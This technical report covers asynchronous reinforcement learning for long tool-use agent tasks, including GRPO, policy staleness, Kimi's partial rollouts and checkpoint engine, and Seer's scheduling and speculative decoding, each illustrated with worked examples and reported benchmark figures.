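# Asynchronous reinforcement learning for long tool-use tasks in open-weight model labs

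## Why slow tool use leaves training hardware idle

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. Many of these tasks now involve tools such as a command line, a database, or a web browser. An attempt can then last from seconds to hours, and a system that waits for every attempt to finish before it trains leaves expensive chips idle. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids much of this waiting by generating new attempts while training on finished ones, but some of the training data then comes from an older version of the model. Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen team and Reflection, all of which release model weights for download, have described systems for handling the problem.

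### The training loop

Each round of training starts with a batch of tasks. For every attempt at a task, the system opens a sandbox (an isolated container or virtual machine) and gives the model a prompt. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria et al., 2026) gives "build and test the latest Linux kernel on this ARM machine" as a typical prompt. The model writes tokens (words or pieces of words), some of which are reasoning and some of which form a tool call, such as a shell command. The system runs the call in the sandbox and adds the output to the end of the text so far, then the model reads the longer text and writes again. One such exchange is a turn. The attempt ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. A checking program then assigns a reward, for instance 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they fail.

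A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the record of that attempt. The environment is the software the model acts on and the check that scores the result. After receiving the rewards, the trainer updates the model's weights. The model being trained is called the policy, and each update creates a new policy version. Zhipu's report *GLM-4.5* (2025) gives the usual rule that only tokens the model wrote count in the update, not text returned by tools.

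A common method for the update is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It runs the same task several times, often 8 or 16, and compares each rollout's reward with the average of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $K$ is the size of the group, and $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage. Suppose two rollouts out of eight pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the update makes the tokens of the successes more likely and those of the failures less likely. (Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation.) If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Scheduling is awkward because no rollout's advantage can be computed until every rollout in the group has a reward.

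The method is simplest when the policy being updated also produced the rollouts. When an older version produced them, the data is off-policy, and the trainer measures how far the two versions differ using the importance ratio. This is the probability the current policy gives a token divided by the probability the older version gave it during generation. A token whose probability rose from 0.20 to 0.30 has a ratio of 1.5. Trainers multiply the token's contribution by this ratio and usually limit how far the ratio can move from 1. Stale data needs further corrections, which this report covers later in discussing GLM-5.2.

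For every token it reads or writes, the model computes intermediate results that it will need again for each later token. The generation software stores them in a KV cache, so that a model 20,000 tokens into a task can write the next one without reprocessing the earlier ones. *WAR* (2026) reports that the cache for a single long request can grow to tens of gigabytes. When memory runs short, the software discards some rollouts' caches and must reprocess their whole text before they can continue. Pausing a rollout, or lending its chip to another job, carries the same risk.

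### What makes a task long

"Long-horizon" is a loose label, because a task's horizon has at least three measures and they do not track each other well.

The length of a task can be measured in turns or in tokens. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports 30 to 50 turns for SWE-bench tasks (fixing real bugs in open-source projects) and fewer than five for mathematics problems with a tool. But a mathematics problem may involve far more reasoning per turn, so it can use many tokens in few turns. Tool output also adds to the token count. In one bug fix measured in *Libra* (2026), tools returned 12,500 tokens and the whole sequence came to more than 21,000. Another bug fix had only 1,000 tokens of tool output and stayed under 8,000 in total.

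Long sequences take much longer to generate than to train on. When sequences in *Libra*'s test grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, rollout time rose 95-fold, from 30 seconds to 2,850, while training time rose 3.9-fold, from 135 seconds to 527. Generation has to produce tokens one after another, whereas training already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel.

Whether chips wait depends on a rollout's clock time. Coding-agent rollouts in *Dockerless* (2026) took an average of 2,308 seconds, or about 38 minutes, plus 41 to 180 seconds for scoring. A rollout with one command that runs a test suite for an hour would use few turns and tokens but take a very long time. Clock time also depends on the hardware. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same database-query workload on two sets of GPUs, the chips that do both generation and training. The slowest rollout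 took 157 seconds on eight H200s and 432 seconds on four weaker L40S GPUs.

### Three causes of waiting

While a compiler or test suite runs, the model can't generate more text for that rollout. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues measured this wait on three workloads. Tools took 43% of the average rollout's time on terminal tasks, 12% on video questions and 7% on database queries. In the slowest percentile of terminal tasks, the share was above 92%. However, the terminal runs used small models and stopped rollouts at 2,048 tokens, which kept generation short and so raised the tools' share. A waiting rollout also need not leave the GPU idle, because a GPU normally serves many rollouts at once and can keep generating text for the others. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a pipeline that relies on this overlap, with at least twice as many workers running rollouts as preparing environments.

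Preparing the environment can take as long as using it. Gao and colleagues profiled training on SWE-bench tasks, where each rollout needs its own container. A normal step took 366 seconds, with 15% of that time spent starting environments. When some environments failed to start properly, the average step took 513 seconds, and start-up took 78% of the rollout time. In their production runs, such failures happened about once every ten steps.

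**Waiting for the slowest rollout.** Overlap stops helping near the end of a batch, when there are no other rollouts left to run. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Heddle*, write the duration of a batch as

$$T = \max_i \left( T_{\text{queue}}^{(i)} + N^{(i)} \cdot t \cdot \alpha^{(i)} + T_{\text{tool}}^{(i)} \right)$$

For each rollout $i$, the terms are the time spent queueing for a GPU, generating, and waiting for tools. Generation time is the number of tokens $N$ multiplied by the time per token $t$ and by a factor $\alpha$ for the slowdown from sharing the chip. The max matters most because a batch lasts as long as its longest rollout, and in the reported measurements the longest took more than four times the median.

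These stragglers are hard to spot in advance because two rollouts of the same task can diverge completely. Zhang and colleagues describe two attempts at a programming problem that begin with similar code. One passes the example tests and stops, while the other fails and goes through several rounds of debugging.

GRPO makes the idle time worse because one slow rollout holds up its whole group. *Pacemaker* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Ant Group, illustrates this with 56 finished rollouts. They could form seven complete groups of eight, all ready for training, or eight groups that are each missing one rollout, none of which the trainer can use.

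Slow tools also cause the most idle time at the end of a batch. A 20-minute tool call matters little while the chip has other work, but if the call is in the last unfinished rollout, all the hardware has to wait for it.

**Switching between generation and training.** Many systems are colocated, meaning that the same GPUs alternate between generation and training. At each switch, the system has to move one program's data out of memory and the other's in. Jacob and colleagues found that this took between 0.2% and 3.6% of GPU time, so it is usually the smallest of the three. Qu and colleagues recorded 22 seconds for one switch in a larger cluster. The indirect effect may matter more, because the GPUs drop their KV caches when they all switch to training, and the system later has to reprocess the text of any unfinished rollout. A disaggregated system avoids the switch by giving generation and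 training separate GPUs, but it has to send the new weights over a network after every update. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Gao and colleagues measured 9 seconds over a fast connection and 30 over an ordinary one.

### An example with eight slots

Suppose a system has eight slots, each running one rollout. Seven rollouts take 12 minutes and the eighth takes 60. In a synchronous loop, where training starts only when the whole batch is done, the slots are occupied for

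$$7 \times 12 + 1 \times 60 = 144$$

slot-minutes, out of $8 \times 60 = 480$ available. They are busy 30% of the time. The other 336 slot-minutes would have been enough for 28 more of the short rollouts.

The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that a slot is a fixed share of a chip. To produce each token, a GPU must read the model's weights from memory, and it can use one reading for many rollouts. A chip with one rollout left therefore does almost as much reading as before for far less output, but still counts as busy. The last rollout may speed up a little, though, once it has the chip to itself.

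Real batches look similar. In one group of eight rollouts that Qu and colleagues recorded, seven finished within 148 seconds and the last took 470. The same arithmetic gives at most 40% occupancy for that group. Time is also wasted across the whole batch, where the first 48 of 64 groups finished in 314 seconds and the last 16 needed another 187.

A smaller share of chip time is lost over a whole training step, because all the chips are busy during the training phase. Jacob and colleagues counted GPU-hours for synchronous, colocated runs on mathematics and database tasks. Chips were idle for 12.7% to 30.0% of the time, depending on the task and hardware, and spent a further 2.5% to 9.8% generating inefficiently, with few rollouts per chip. These tasks were short compared with those of coding agents. The longest database rollout took about seven minutes on the slower hardware, so a workload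 with hour-long stragglers could easily waste a larger share of chip time.

### More chips do not fix it

An obvious response is to give generation more GPUs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, a September 2026 paper from the University of Science and Technology of China, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, tested how far this goes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on SWE-bench with 8 GPUs for training and between 16 and 32 for rollouts. Even with 32, four times as many as training had, rollouts took 81.8% of the run time. (The share appears to count the two stages' durations added together: they report that rollouts took 4.5 to 5.7 times as long as training, and 4.5 parts out of 5.5 is 81.8%.)

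Going from 16 to 24 rollout GPUs, a 50% increase, cut rollout time by 10.3%. The next eight GPUs cut another 8.9% of the original time. With more GPUs, each one serves fewer rollouts but still has to read the full weights for every token, and the model can't write its second turn until the first tool call returns. Zhu and colleagues also estimated that with unlimited workers, each handling one rollout, generation would still take 216 seconds against 164 for training, leaving the training GPUs idle about 24% of the time. The estimate uses the average rollout's duration, so it understates the delay from stragglers.

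Other measurements show a similar pattern, with somewhat different numbers. In *ROSE* (2026), rollouts took over 70% of the time on two game-like agent tasks. Gao and colleagues dispute the common claim that generation overwhelmingly dominates, since it accounted for only 54% of a step in their SWE-bench profile. The disagreement is partly about what to count, because training took 23% of that step and the remaining 77% included environment start-up and other overheads as well as generation.

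### From synchronous to asynchronous

If more hardware cannot close the gap, the remaining option is to change which parts of the system wait for others. The synchronous loop in the example is the strictest arrangement, since every rollout in a batch comes from the current policy. A less strict arrangement, which Moonshot uses for its Kimi models, is partial rollouts. The system ends the generation phase before the slowest rollouts finish, saves them, and resumes them in a later iteration. The early part of a resumed rollout therefore comes from an older policy than the later part.

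A system can go further by running generation and training at the same time, normally on separate GPUs with a queue between them. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of sixteen open-source training libraries, sorts them by the depth of this queue. With a depth of one, the system generates the next batch while it trains on the current one. Deeper queues hold several batches at once, and some systems set no limit on depth. In the table below, staleness is the number of policy versions between the one that generated a token and the one being trained on it.

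| Design | What it wastes | What it makes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synchronous | Chips idle until the longest rollout ends | Nothing |
| Partial rollouts | Generation and training still take turns; resumed rollouts may need their KV caches rebuilt | The earlier parts of resumed rollouts |
| One batch ahead | Whichever side finishes its batch first has to wait | Rollouts, by one version |
| Queue with a limit | Generation stops at the limit; the trainer stops when the queue is empty | Rollouts, up to the limit |
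| Fully asynchronous, no fixed limit | The trainer still idles if rollouts arrive too slowly | Potentially everything, and long rollouts most |

The eight-slot example shows why long rollouts become the most stale. If each free slot immediately starts a new 12-minute rollout and the trainer updates after every eight finished rollouts, the system finishes 36 rollouts in an hour instead of eight, ignoring groups and the time that updates take. But the trainer has made three updates by minute 48, so the 60-minute rollout's opening tokens are at least three versions old when it finishes, while the short rollouts next to it in the queue are much fresher.

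The *Recipe* documentation for verl, a widely used open-source training library, reports a speed-up of 2.35 to 2.67 times from fully asynchronous training of a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, with no significant effect on results. In *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), an asynchronous pipeline kept average GPU compute utilization at 93.2%, compared with 45.2% with verl. Utilization is weaker evidence than speed because a GPU can be fully occupied with data that does little to improve the model.

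Most of the speedup from asynchrony seems to come from running just one batch ahead. Gao and colleagues' system was 2.05 times as fast as a synchronous baseline, 1.35 times as fast as one that ran one batch ahead, and 1.31 times as fast as a more fully asynchronous one. These ratios imply that the one-batch-ahead baseline ran at about 1.5 times the synchronous speed and the more asynchronous one only slightly faster, although the baselines probably differed in other ways too. Qu and colleagues varied the number of extra batches in flight. One extra batch raised throughput to 1.25 times the synchronous level, and two or three raised it to between 1.36 and 1.40 times, but the added work competed for cache memory, and the batch the trainer was waiting for stopped arriving any sooner.

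Letting rollouts lag behind the current policy reduces idle time but can make learning worse. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) define a system's performance as the number of samples processed per unit of time multiplied by the improvement each sample brings, so doubling the first while halving the second gains nothing. They describe a "staleness dilemma", in which a small lag leaves too much of the waiting in place and a large one makes training unstable. Jacob and colleagues try to avoid this tradeoff by finding ways to fill idle time while keeping every rollout on the current policy.

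The best design depends on how uneven the rollouts are, and a lab can use more than one. Zhipu's team found the synchronous, colocated design more effective for mathematics and single-answer coding problems. For software-engineering agents, whose rollouts are slow and vary widely in length, it used separate GPUs and asynchronous training. Its slime framework supports both designs.

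## How Kimi pauses long tasks and resumes them later

Moonshot introduced its version of partial rollouts in *Kimi K1.5*, a January 2025 report on a model that reasons at length before it answers. The lab wanted to train on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens without having the longest ones delay each batch. Moonshot designed the method for long chains of reasoning and later applied it to agents that use tools.

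### How a pause works

Each K1.5 iteration has a rollout phase followed by a training phase. In the rollout phase, each rollout gets a fixed budget of output tokens. Rollouts that finish within the budget go into a replay buffer, which supplies the trainer's data. A rollout that reaches the budget before finishing is saved in the same buffer as an unfinished segment, and the model continues it in the next rollout phase with updated weights. The system also detects rollouts in which the model keeps repeating itself. It ends these early so they don't take up space in later iterations, and it can also penalize them.

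The model never rewrites a saved segment, so each iteration generates only new text. When the rollout ends, it receives one reward for the whole attempt. The trainer can then leave some of the rollout's segments out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Moonshot does not say how it chooses them.

Suppose the budget is 32,000 tokens, a rollout needs 80,000, and it starts when the policy is at version 10. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

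| Iteration | What happens to the rollout | Tokens written | Policy version | Staleness at training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Starts, reaches the budget, goes into the buffer | 1 to 32,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 11 | Resumes and reaches the budget again | 32,001 to 64,000 | 11 | 1 |
| 12 | Finishes, gets its reward, enters training | 64,001 to 80,000 | 12 | 0 |

The trainer updates the model on other rollouts in iterations 10 and 11, so the version number goes up. By the time this rollout enters training, older policies have generated 80% of it.

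Leaving the two older segments out of the loss would remove all the stale data, but the model would learn from only 16,000 of the 80,000 tokens, and always from the end of the rollout. If the rollout succeeded because of a good decision in the first few thousand tokens, that decision would get no credit. The longest rollouts would also lose the most data. A lab that cares about long tasks therefore has a strong reason to keep the old segments and correct for their age.

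Pausing one rollout can also make others stale. K1.5 compares each reward with the average for the same problem, as GRPO does. If seven attempts at a problem finish in iteration 10 and the eighth is paused and finishes in iteration 12, a trainer that waits for the full group will use seven rollouts that are two versions old. It could instead average only those seven, but that would leave out the slowest attempt.

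### Correcting for several policy versions

K1.5's training method was built to tolerate some off-policy data. For each rollout $y$, the trainer tries to reduce

$$\left( r(y) - \bar{r} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} \right)^2$$

Here $r(y)$ is the rollout's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability the current policy gives the whole rollout, and $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability under the policy that generated it. The expression is zero when $\pi_\theta(y)$ is $e^{(r(y) - \bar{r})/\tau}$ times $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$. With $\tau = 1$, a rollout that scored 0.75 above average should become about 2.1 times as likely. A larger $\tau$ makes the changes smaller.

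The formula has a single old policy, whereas three different versions wrote the rollout in the table. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL*, work out how to handle this for importance sampling, the general technique of reweighting off-policy data. The trainer has to compare each token with the version that actually wrote it. For the example, the logarithm of the ratio becomes

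$$\sum_{t=1}^{32{,}000} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{10}(y_t)} + \sum_{t=32{,}001}^{64{,}000} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{11}(y_t)} + \sum_{t=64{,}001}^{80{,}000} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{12}(y_t)}$$

where each probability is that of token $y_t$ given the text before it. With this bookkeeping, the estimate is still correct on average. It may be more or less noisy than if one old policy had written everything. This is a mathematical argument about standard importance sampling, and Kimi's squared loss is a different objective, so it doesn't show that Kimi's training is unbiased. Tong and colleagues' experiments were still in progress in March 2026.

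### The cost of resuming

A resumed rollout also needs a new KV cache, because a saved one would contain results computed with the old weights. In the example, the updated model must reprocess 32,000 tokens in iteration 11 and 64,000 in iteration 12.

Reading is much faster than writing, but Tong and colleagues show that the computation it requires grows quickly as rollouts get longer. In attention, the model relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes work proportional to the square of the text's length. Longer rollouts also have more pauses, so the total work rises with roughly the cube of the length. If reading 32,000 tokens takes one unit of attention work, the example rollout needs 1 + 4 = 5 extra units. A rollout of 160,000 tokens would have four pauses and need 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, six times as much for twice the length. A larger budget reduces the number of pauses but makes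 each rollout phase longer.

Instead of using a token budget, a system can pause all unfinished rollouts once it has enough finished ones to train on. Moonshot describes K1.5 differently, but Tong and colleagues say it works this way. *APRIL* (2025) is an open implementation of this method. It starts more rollouts than the batch needs, stops when the batch is full, and keeps the unfinished ones for the next iteration. Its code works on both NVIDIA and AMD chips and is part of Zhipu's slime framework.

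For tool use, I'd expect counting finished rollouts to work better than counting tokens.

 A rollout stuck in a slow tool call could hold up the batch without ever reaching a token budget.

### Why this is still synchronous training

Moonshot kept partial rollouts for *Kimi K2* (July 2025), a model with about a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion for each token. K2 was meant for agents, and some of its training tasks ran for a long time. Partial rollouts let these tasks pause and resume, but Moonshot describes the training as "synchronized" and colocated, so generation and training never overlap.

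Many accounts blur the difference between synchronous and asynchronous training, partly because Moonshot uses the word "asynchronous" for something else. In K1.5, it means that one rollout worker can start a new task while another is still busy with a long one. All the workers still stop when the training phase begins. Tong and colleagues also class K1.5 as synchronous and contrast it with AReaL and PipelineRL, which interrupt rollouts whenever the trainer produces new weights.

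Synchronous training with pauses doesn't necessarily use fresher data than asynchronous training. In the earlier example, eight slots run seven rollouts of 12 minutes and one of 60. If the system pauses the long rollout at minute 12, every slot stays busy and the rollout phase takes 12 minutes instead of 60. The long rollout then needs five phases, so its opening is four versions old when it enters training, compared with at least three in the asynchronous version of the example.

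Pausing is also harder for an agent than for a model that only reasons. A model can continue a mathematics solution from its text alone, but a half-finished software task also depends on the files and running programs in its sandbox, so the system has to keep the sandbox running or save its state. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a web-research agent released a month before K2, averaged 23 steps per task. A summary from Moonshot AI describes "turn-level" partial rollouts for this agent, which suggests that the system pauses between turns to avoid cutting off a tool call. The summary also reports a 1.5-fold speed-up over "traditional approaches" but doesn't define them, so the figure is hard to interpret.

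### Covering tool delays

Partial rollouts deal with waits at the end of a batch. To handle waits in the middle when training K2, Moonshot runs heavy environments, such as virtual machines, as separate services that it can expand without adding GPUs. It also runs many rollouts at once to keep the GPUs busy during tool calls. Its sandbox system for coding tasks supports more than 10,000 simultaneous sandboxes.

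Starting that many sandboxes takes time too. For K1.5, Moonshot had already replaced Docker, the usual container software, with a lighter alternative, which cut a container's start-up time from 0.12 seconds to 0.04. A 16-core machine could then start 120 containers per second instead of 27, so it would need about 83 seconds to start 10,000 containers, compared with 370 before. Containers that hold a whole software project are probably slower to start.

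Moonshot doesn't report how much GPU time these measures save.

### Updating a trillion parameters

In K2's colocated system, switching back to training is fairly simple, because the training software's data stays in the machines' ordinary memory and only has to be moved back to the GPUs. Switching to generation is harder because the training and generation programs divide the model among the GPUs differently, so each GPU needs a different piece of the new weights from the one it held during training.

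Moonshot considered sending the weights through a shared file system, but estimated that this would need several petabytes per second of total bandwidth. It built a "checkpoint engine" instead, which runs on the training machines and works as follows:

1. Each checkpoint worker copies its local part of the new weights from the training software.
2. The workers broadcast these parts to each other, so the full set of weights passes through every worker.
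3. The generation software on each machine takes only the pieces it needs.

The engine handles one parameter group at a time and overlaps these steps, so no machine has to hold a second full copy of the model.

Broadcasting everything moves several times more data than necessary, but Moonshot found it faster because the machines spend less time coordinating and make better use of the network. It also keeps each program independent of how the other divides the model. A full update takes less than 30 seconds. K1.5's switch from training to generation took just under a minute, although that figure includes more than the transfer of weights.

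A thirty-second switch between generation and training takes up 5% of a ten-minute iteration and less than 1% of an hour-long one. When agent tasks are long, the switching time alone gives Moonshot little reason to run them on separate chips.

### A budget that ends the rollout

K2 has another token budget, which applies to the whole response and varies by type of task. If a response exceeds it, the system cuts the response off and penalizes it. K1.5's budget instead applies to one iteration, and a rollout that reaches it continues later.

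Suppose three of the eight rollouts in a group succeed and receive a reward of 1, four fail and receive 0, and one exceeds the token budget and receives −0.5. The average reward is 0.31, so each failed rollout has an advantage of −0.31 and the over-long rollout has −0.81. Training pushes the model away from the over-long rollout more than twice as strongly as from a failed one, even if the over-long rollout would have succeeded with more tokens.

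Moonshot set the budget to limit the cost of using the model. Reinforcement learning tends to make responses longer, and outside of reasoning tasks the benefit often doesn't justify the added cost. Kimi-Researcher's training discourages long rollouts more gently. Step $i$ of a successful rollout with $T$ steps receives the reward multiplied by $\gamma^{T-i}$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, the first step of a 10-step success would receive 63% of the reward, while the first step of a 50-step success would receive only 8%.

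*Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) reports that models trained under strict token budgets often kept their reasoning short even when they later had more tokens available and a harder problem to solve. Moonshot's remedy, Toggle, alternates every few iterations between enforcing the budget and letting the model write up to the maximum length. The budget applies only to problems where the model's average accuracy is already above a threshold. Moonshot sets each problem's budget from the lengths of correct responses at the start of training. On an earlier Kimi model, Toggle shortened output by 25% to 30% with little effect on scores.

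### What K2.5 changed

K2.5 inherits K2's training infrastructure "with minimal modifications", so it probably still alternates between generation and training on the same chips. The main change to rollouts is a program called the Rollout Manager, which runs up to 100,000 agent tasks at once and still supports partial rollouts. Each task runs independently, takes an environment from a shared pool, and can start further tasks. The 100,000 figure isn't directly comparable with K2's 10,000, which is a count of sandboxes.

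The system also records each token's probability as the model generates it. This gives the trainer the denominator of the importance ratio, even for rollouts generated by several policy versions. Moonshot says it does this to correct for differences between the generation and training software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical.

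K2.5's update uses these ratios token by token. If a token's ratio falls outside a fixed range, the trainer ignores that token's reward signal. With a range of 0.5 to 2, for instance, it would ignore the signal for a token with a ratio of 2.5. The more common clipping method, from an algorithm called PPO, also depends on whether the advantage is positive or negative, while K2.5's depends only on the ratio. Moonshot found K2.5's method essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. With partial rollouts, this method lets the trainer keep old tokens on which the policy has barely changed, instead of leaving out whole segments.

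### Agent Swarm

Pausing a long task spreads it over several iterations but doesn't shorten it. K2.5's Agent Swarm tries to shorten long tasks by training a model to divide the work. The main agent, called the orchestrator, can create sub-agents to work on parts of the task in parallel and collect their answers.

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the trainer treats their answers like the output of any other tool. Moonshot chose this because a final reward doesn't reveal which agent deserves the credit, since an attempt can fail despite a sub-agent's good work or succeed despite its bad work. The sub-agents' tokens also never enter the loss, so running them on older versions of the model doesn't create off-policy data.

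Early in training, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot added a small reward for creating sub-agents. This reward alone would encourage the orchestrator to create many pointless sub-agents, so another reward depends on whether they finish their assignments. Both rewards shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the result.

Moonshot limits the length of these rollouts by "critical steps":

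$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

The critical-step count for each stage $t$ includes the orchestrator's own steps and those of its slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start four sub-agents, which need 10, 12, 9 and 30 steps, and then one step to write the answer. The total is 63 steps, but only 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 are critical. If the orchestrator divided the same work evenly, the slowest sub-agent would need 16 steps and the critical count would fall to 18. Waiting for the slowest sub-agent is like waiting for the slowest rollout in a batch, but here the model can learn to avoid the delay.

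On WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting many facts from the web, the swarm reached a given accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with the largest speedup at the highest accuracy targets. These speedups are in elapsed time for the finished model, so they don't show that training became 4.5 times faster. A swarm may also use more computation in total.

Accuracy also improved, from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch and from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information. However, a single agent that cleared its history whenever its context filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp. Much of the BrowseComp gain may therefore come from keeping each agent's context short, which doesn't require parallel work.

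### Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot released its next major model, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot trained it with contexts of up to a million tokens and ran its agent training in 51 million sandboxes. That number is presumably a total for all of training, so it gives little indication of how many ran at once. Each sandbox was a microVM, a very small virtual machine that isolates programs more strongly than a container. Moonshot released the software that runs them, AgentENV, under an open-source license on 27 July, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

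Moonshot also divided the training itself among nine expert models, according to *Kimi K3* by Diogenes and Oratis. Each was trained by reinforcement learning for a particular domain and level of reasoning effort, and Moonshot then combined them into one model. Training them separately may keep very short and very long tasks out of the same batch, though reasoning effort is only a rough guide to how long a task takes.

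K3's design should also reduce the compute and memory needed to resume long rollouts. In 69 of its 93 attention layers, a fixed-size memory replaces the growing KV cache, and the compute needed to reread text in those layers grows linearly with its length rather than quadratically. Based on codepointer's figures, the stored attention state for a million-token rollout takes up about 28 gigabytes, compared with 107 if every layer used K3's other, cache-based form of attention.

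## Speeding up rollouts without using stale data

Partial rollouts keep chips busy by spreading a long attempt over several policy versions. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Moonshot and Tsinghua University that instead finishes every rollout in the iteration it started in, and is designed to shorten each iteration.

### The case for synchronous training

In a synchronous loop, every token in the batch comes from the policy that the trainer is about to update. Apart from small mismatches between the generation and training software, the importance ratios all start at 1, so the trainer has no stale data to correct for and no risk of the training collapse that such data can cause.

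Synchronous runs are also easier to reproduce. In an asynchronous system, the contents of a batch depend on which rollouts finish first, and therefore on network delays and failed sandboxes, so two runs with identical settings can train on different data. If a synchronous run goes wrong, engineers don't have to consider differences in rollout timing as a possible cause.

Finishing order can also bias the data, because short rollouts finish first and fill the early batches. In the conference version of the Seer paper, Qin, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by training Moonlight, a small Moonshot model, for 100 iterations each with verl's synchronous loop, Seer, and partial rollouts. The partial-rollout system started twice as many rollouts as it needed and postponed the unfinished ones. Rewards for verl and Seer stayed close, while those for partial rollouts fell behind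 after about 50 iterations and never caught up.

Qin and colleagues blame a shortage of long responses, which they had measured on another model over five iterations. But postponed rollouts finish later, so some of that shortage may appear only in the first iterations. The training run also can't separate the effect of length from that of stale tokens, and it apparently used no correction for stale tokens. Moonshot itself kept partial rollouts in Kimi K2.5, released after the first version of the Seer paper, so the lab evidently did not consider the problem reason enough to drop them.

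### How Seer shortens the rollout phase

The last rollouts to finish are often the ones that started late. In one iteration with a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model, the last 5% to finish started, on average, 42% of the way through the rollout phase. Memory for KV caches ran short, and the system interrupted running rollouts 13,686 times. The average instance (one running copy of the model, on one or more GPUs) was idle for 1,580 seconds, or 37% of the phase. Better scheduling can recover much of this time without changing the training data.

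Many systems assign a whole GRPO group to one instance and leave it there. Seer splits each rollout into chunks with a limited number of tokens. After each chunk, the scheduler can move the rollout to an instance with more free memory. The rollout's KV cache moves with it, through a shared pool of ordinary memory and solid-state drives. The cache stays valid, unlike those of Kimi's paused rollouts, because the weights don't change within an iteration. The transfers took less than 0.1% of the rollout time.

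**Predicting length.** Responses to the same prompt, which form a group, tend to have similar lengths, so Seer runs one response from each group early as a probe. The scheduler prioritizes the probes that have generated the least text so far, so the short ones finish quickly and reveal which groups are short. A group's estimated length is that of its longest finished response, or the maximum allowed length if none has finished. The scheduler then runs the remaining responses, starting with the groups that have the longest estimates.

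The order in which rollouts start affects when they all finish. Suppose two slots have to run one 50-minute rollout and five 10-minute rollouts. If the long one starts first, the other slot runs all the short ones and everything finishes at minute 50. If the short ones start first, the long one can't start until minute 20 and finishes at minute 70.

On the vision-language workload, splitting alone cut tail time, the time spent only on the last 10% of rollouts, by 21%. Adding the length estimates raised the reduction to 89%. Throughput reached 96% of what the scheduler achieved when Qin and colleagues gave it the true lengths in advance.

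**Drafting.** Seer also uses speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the model checks them all in one pass. The model keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects, and the check leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Seer takes its drafts from other responses in the group. It finds where their text matches the last few tokens of the current response, then drafts the tokens that came next. In a simulation, each pass produced 1.70 tokens on average when drafts came only from the response's own earlier text, and 2.53 when they could also come from 15 other responses. Stragglers benefit most because the rest of their group has usually finished.

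If the model accepts each proposed token with probability $\alpha$, a draft of $\gamma$ tokens produces on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens per pass. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a three-token draft gives 1.88 tokens and an eight-token draft gives 2.00, so the extra five barely help. Checking them costs little when a chip has few rollouts, because the chip has to read the model's weights anyway. On a full chip the checks compete with other rollouts, so Seer shortens its drafts or stops using them.

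### What Seer gained

Qin and colleagues compared Seer with verl on three workloads:

| Workload | GPUs | Average response (tokens) | Rollout phase, verl | Rollout phase, Seer | Reduction in tail time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight, mathematics | 32 | 22,386 | 3,910 s | 2,181 s | 84% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, text and images | 128 | 7,615 | 3,957 s | 1,922 s | 94% |
| Kimi K2, mathematics | 256 | 38,959 | 12,202 s | 8,267 s | 72% |

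Throughput in tokens per second rose by between 44% and 104%, with the largest model gaining least. On Kimi K2, splitting raised throughput to 1.16 times the baseline, adding length estimates raised it to 1.27 times, and adding drafting raised it to 1.53 times.

These figures cover only the rollout phase, which took 63% of an iteration for the vision-language model and 87% for Kimi K2. If those shares describe the baseline, whole iterations became about 1.5 times as fast for the vision-language model and 1.4 times as fast for Kimi K2.

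Seer's throughput was also 43% higher than that of partial rollouts on the vision-language workload. However, drafting alone accounted for a gain of about 31% on that workload, and a system with partial rollouts could use drafting too. Qin and colleagues did not compare Seer with fully asynchronous training, although another of their baselines used a scheduling method from an asynchronous system.

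All three workloads are reasoning tasks without tools, so the only waiting comes from uneven token generation. *WAR* applies similar ideas to synchronous software-engineering agents that take up to 120 turns. With Qwen3-32B, it raised rollout throughput by 1.4 times under light load and up to 1.6 times under heavy load.

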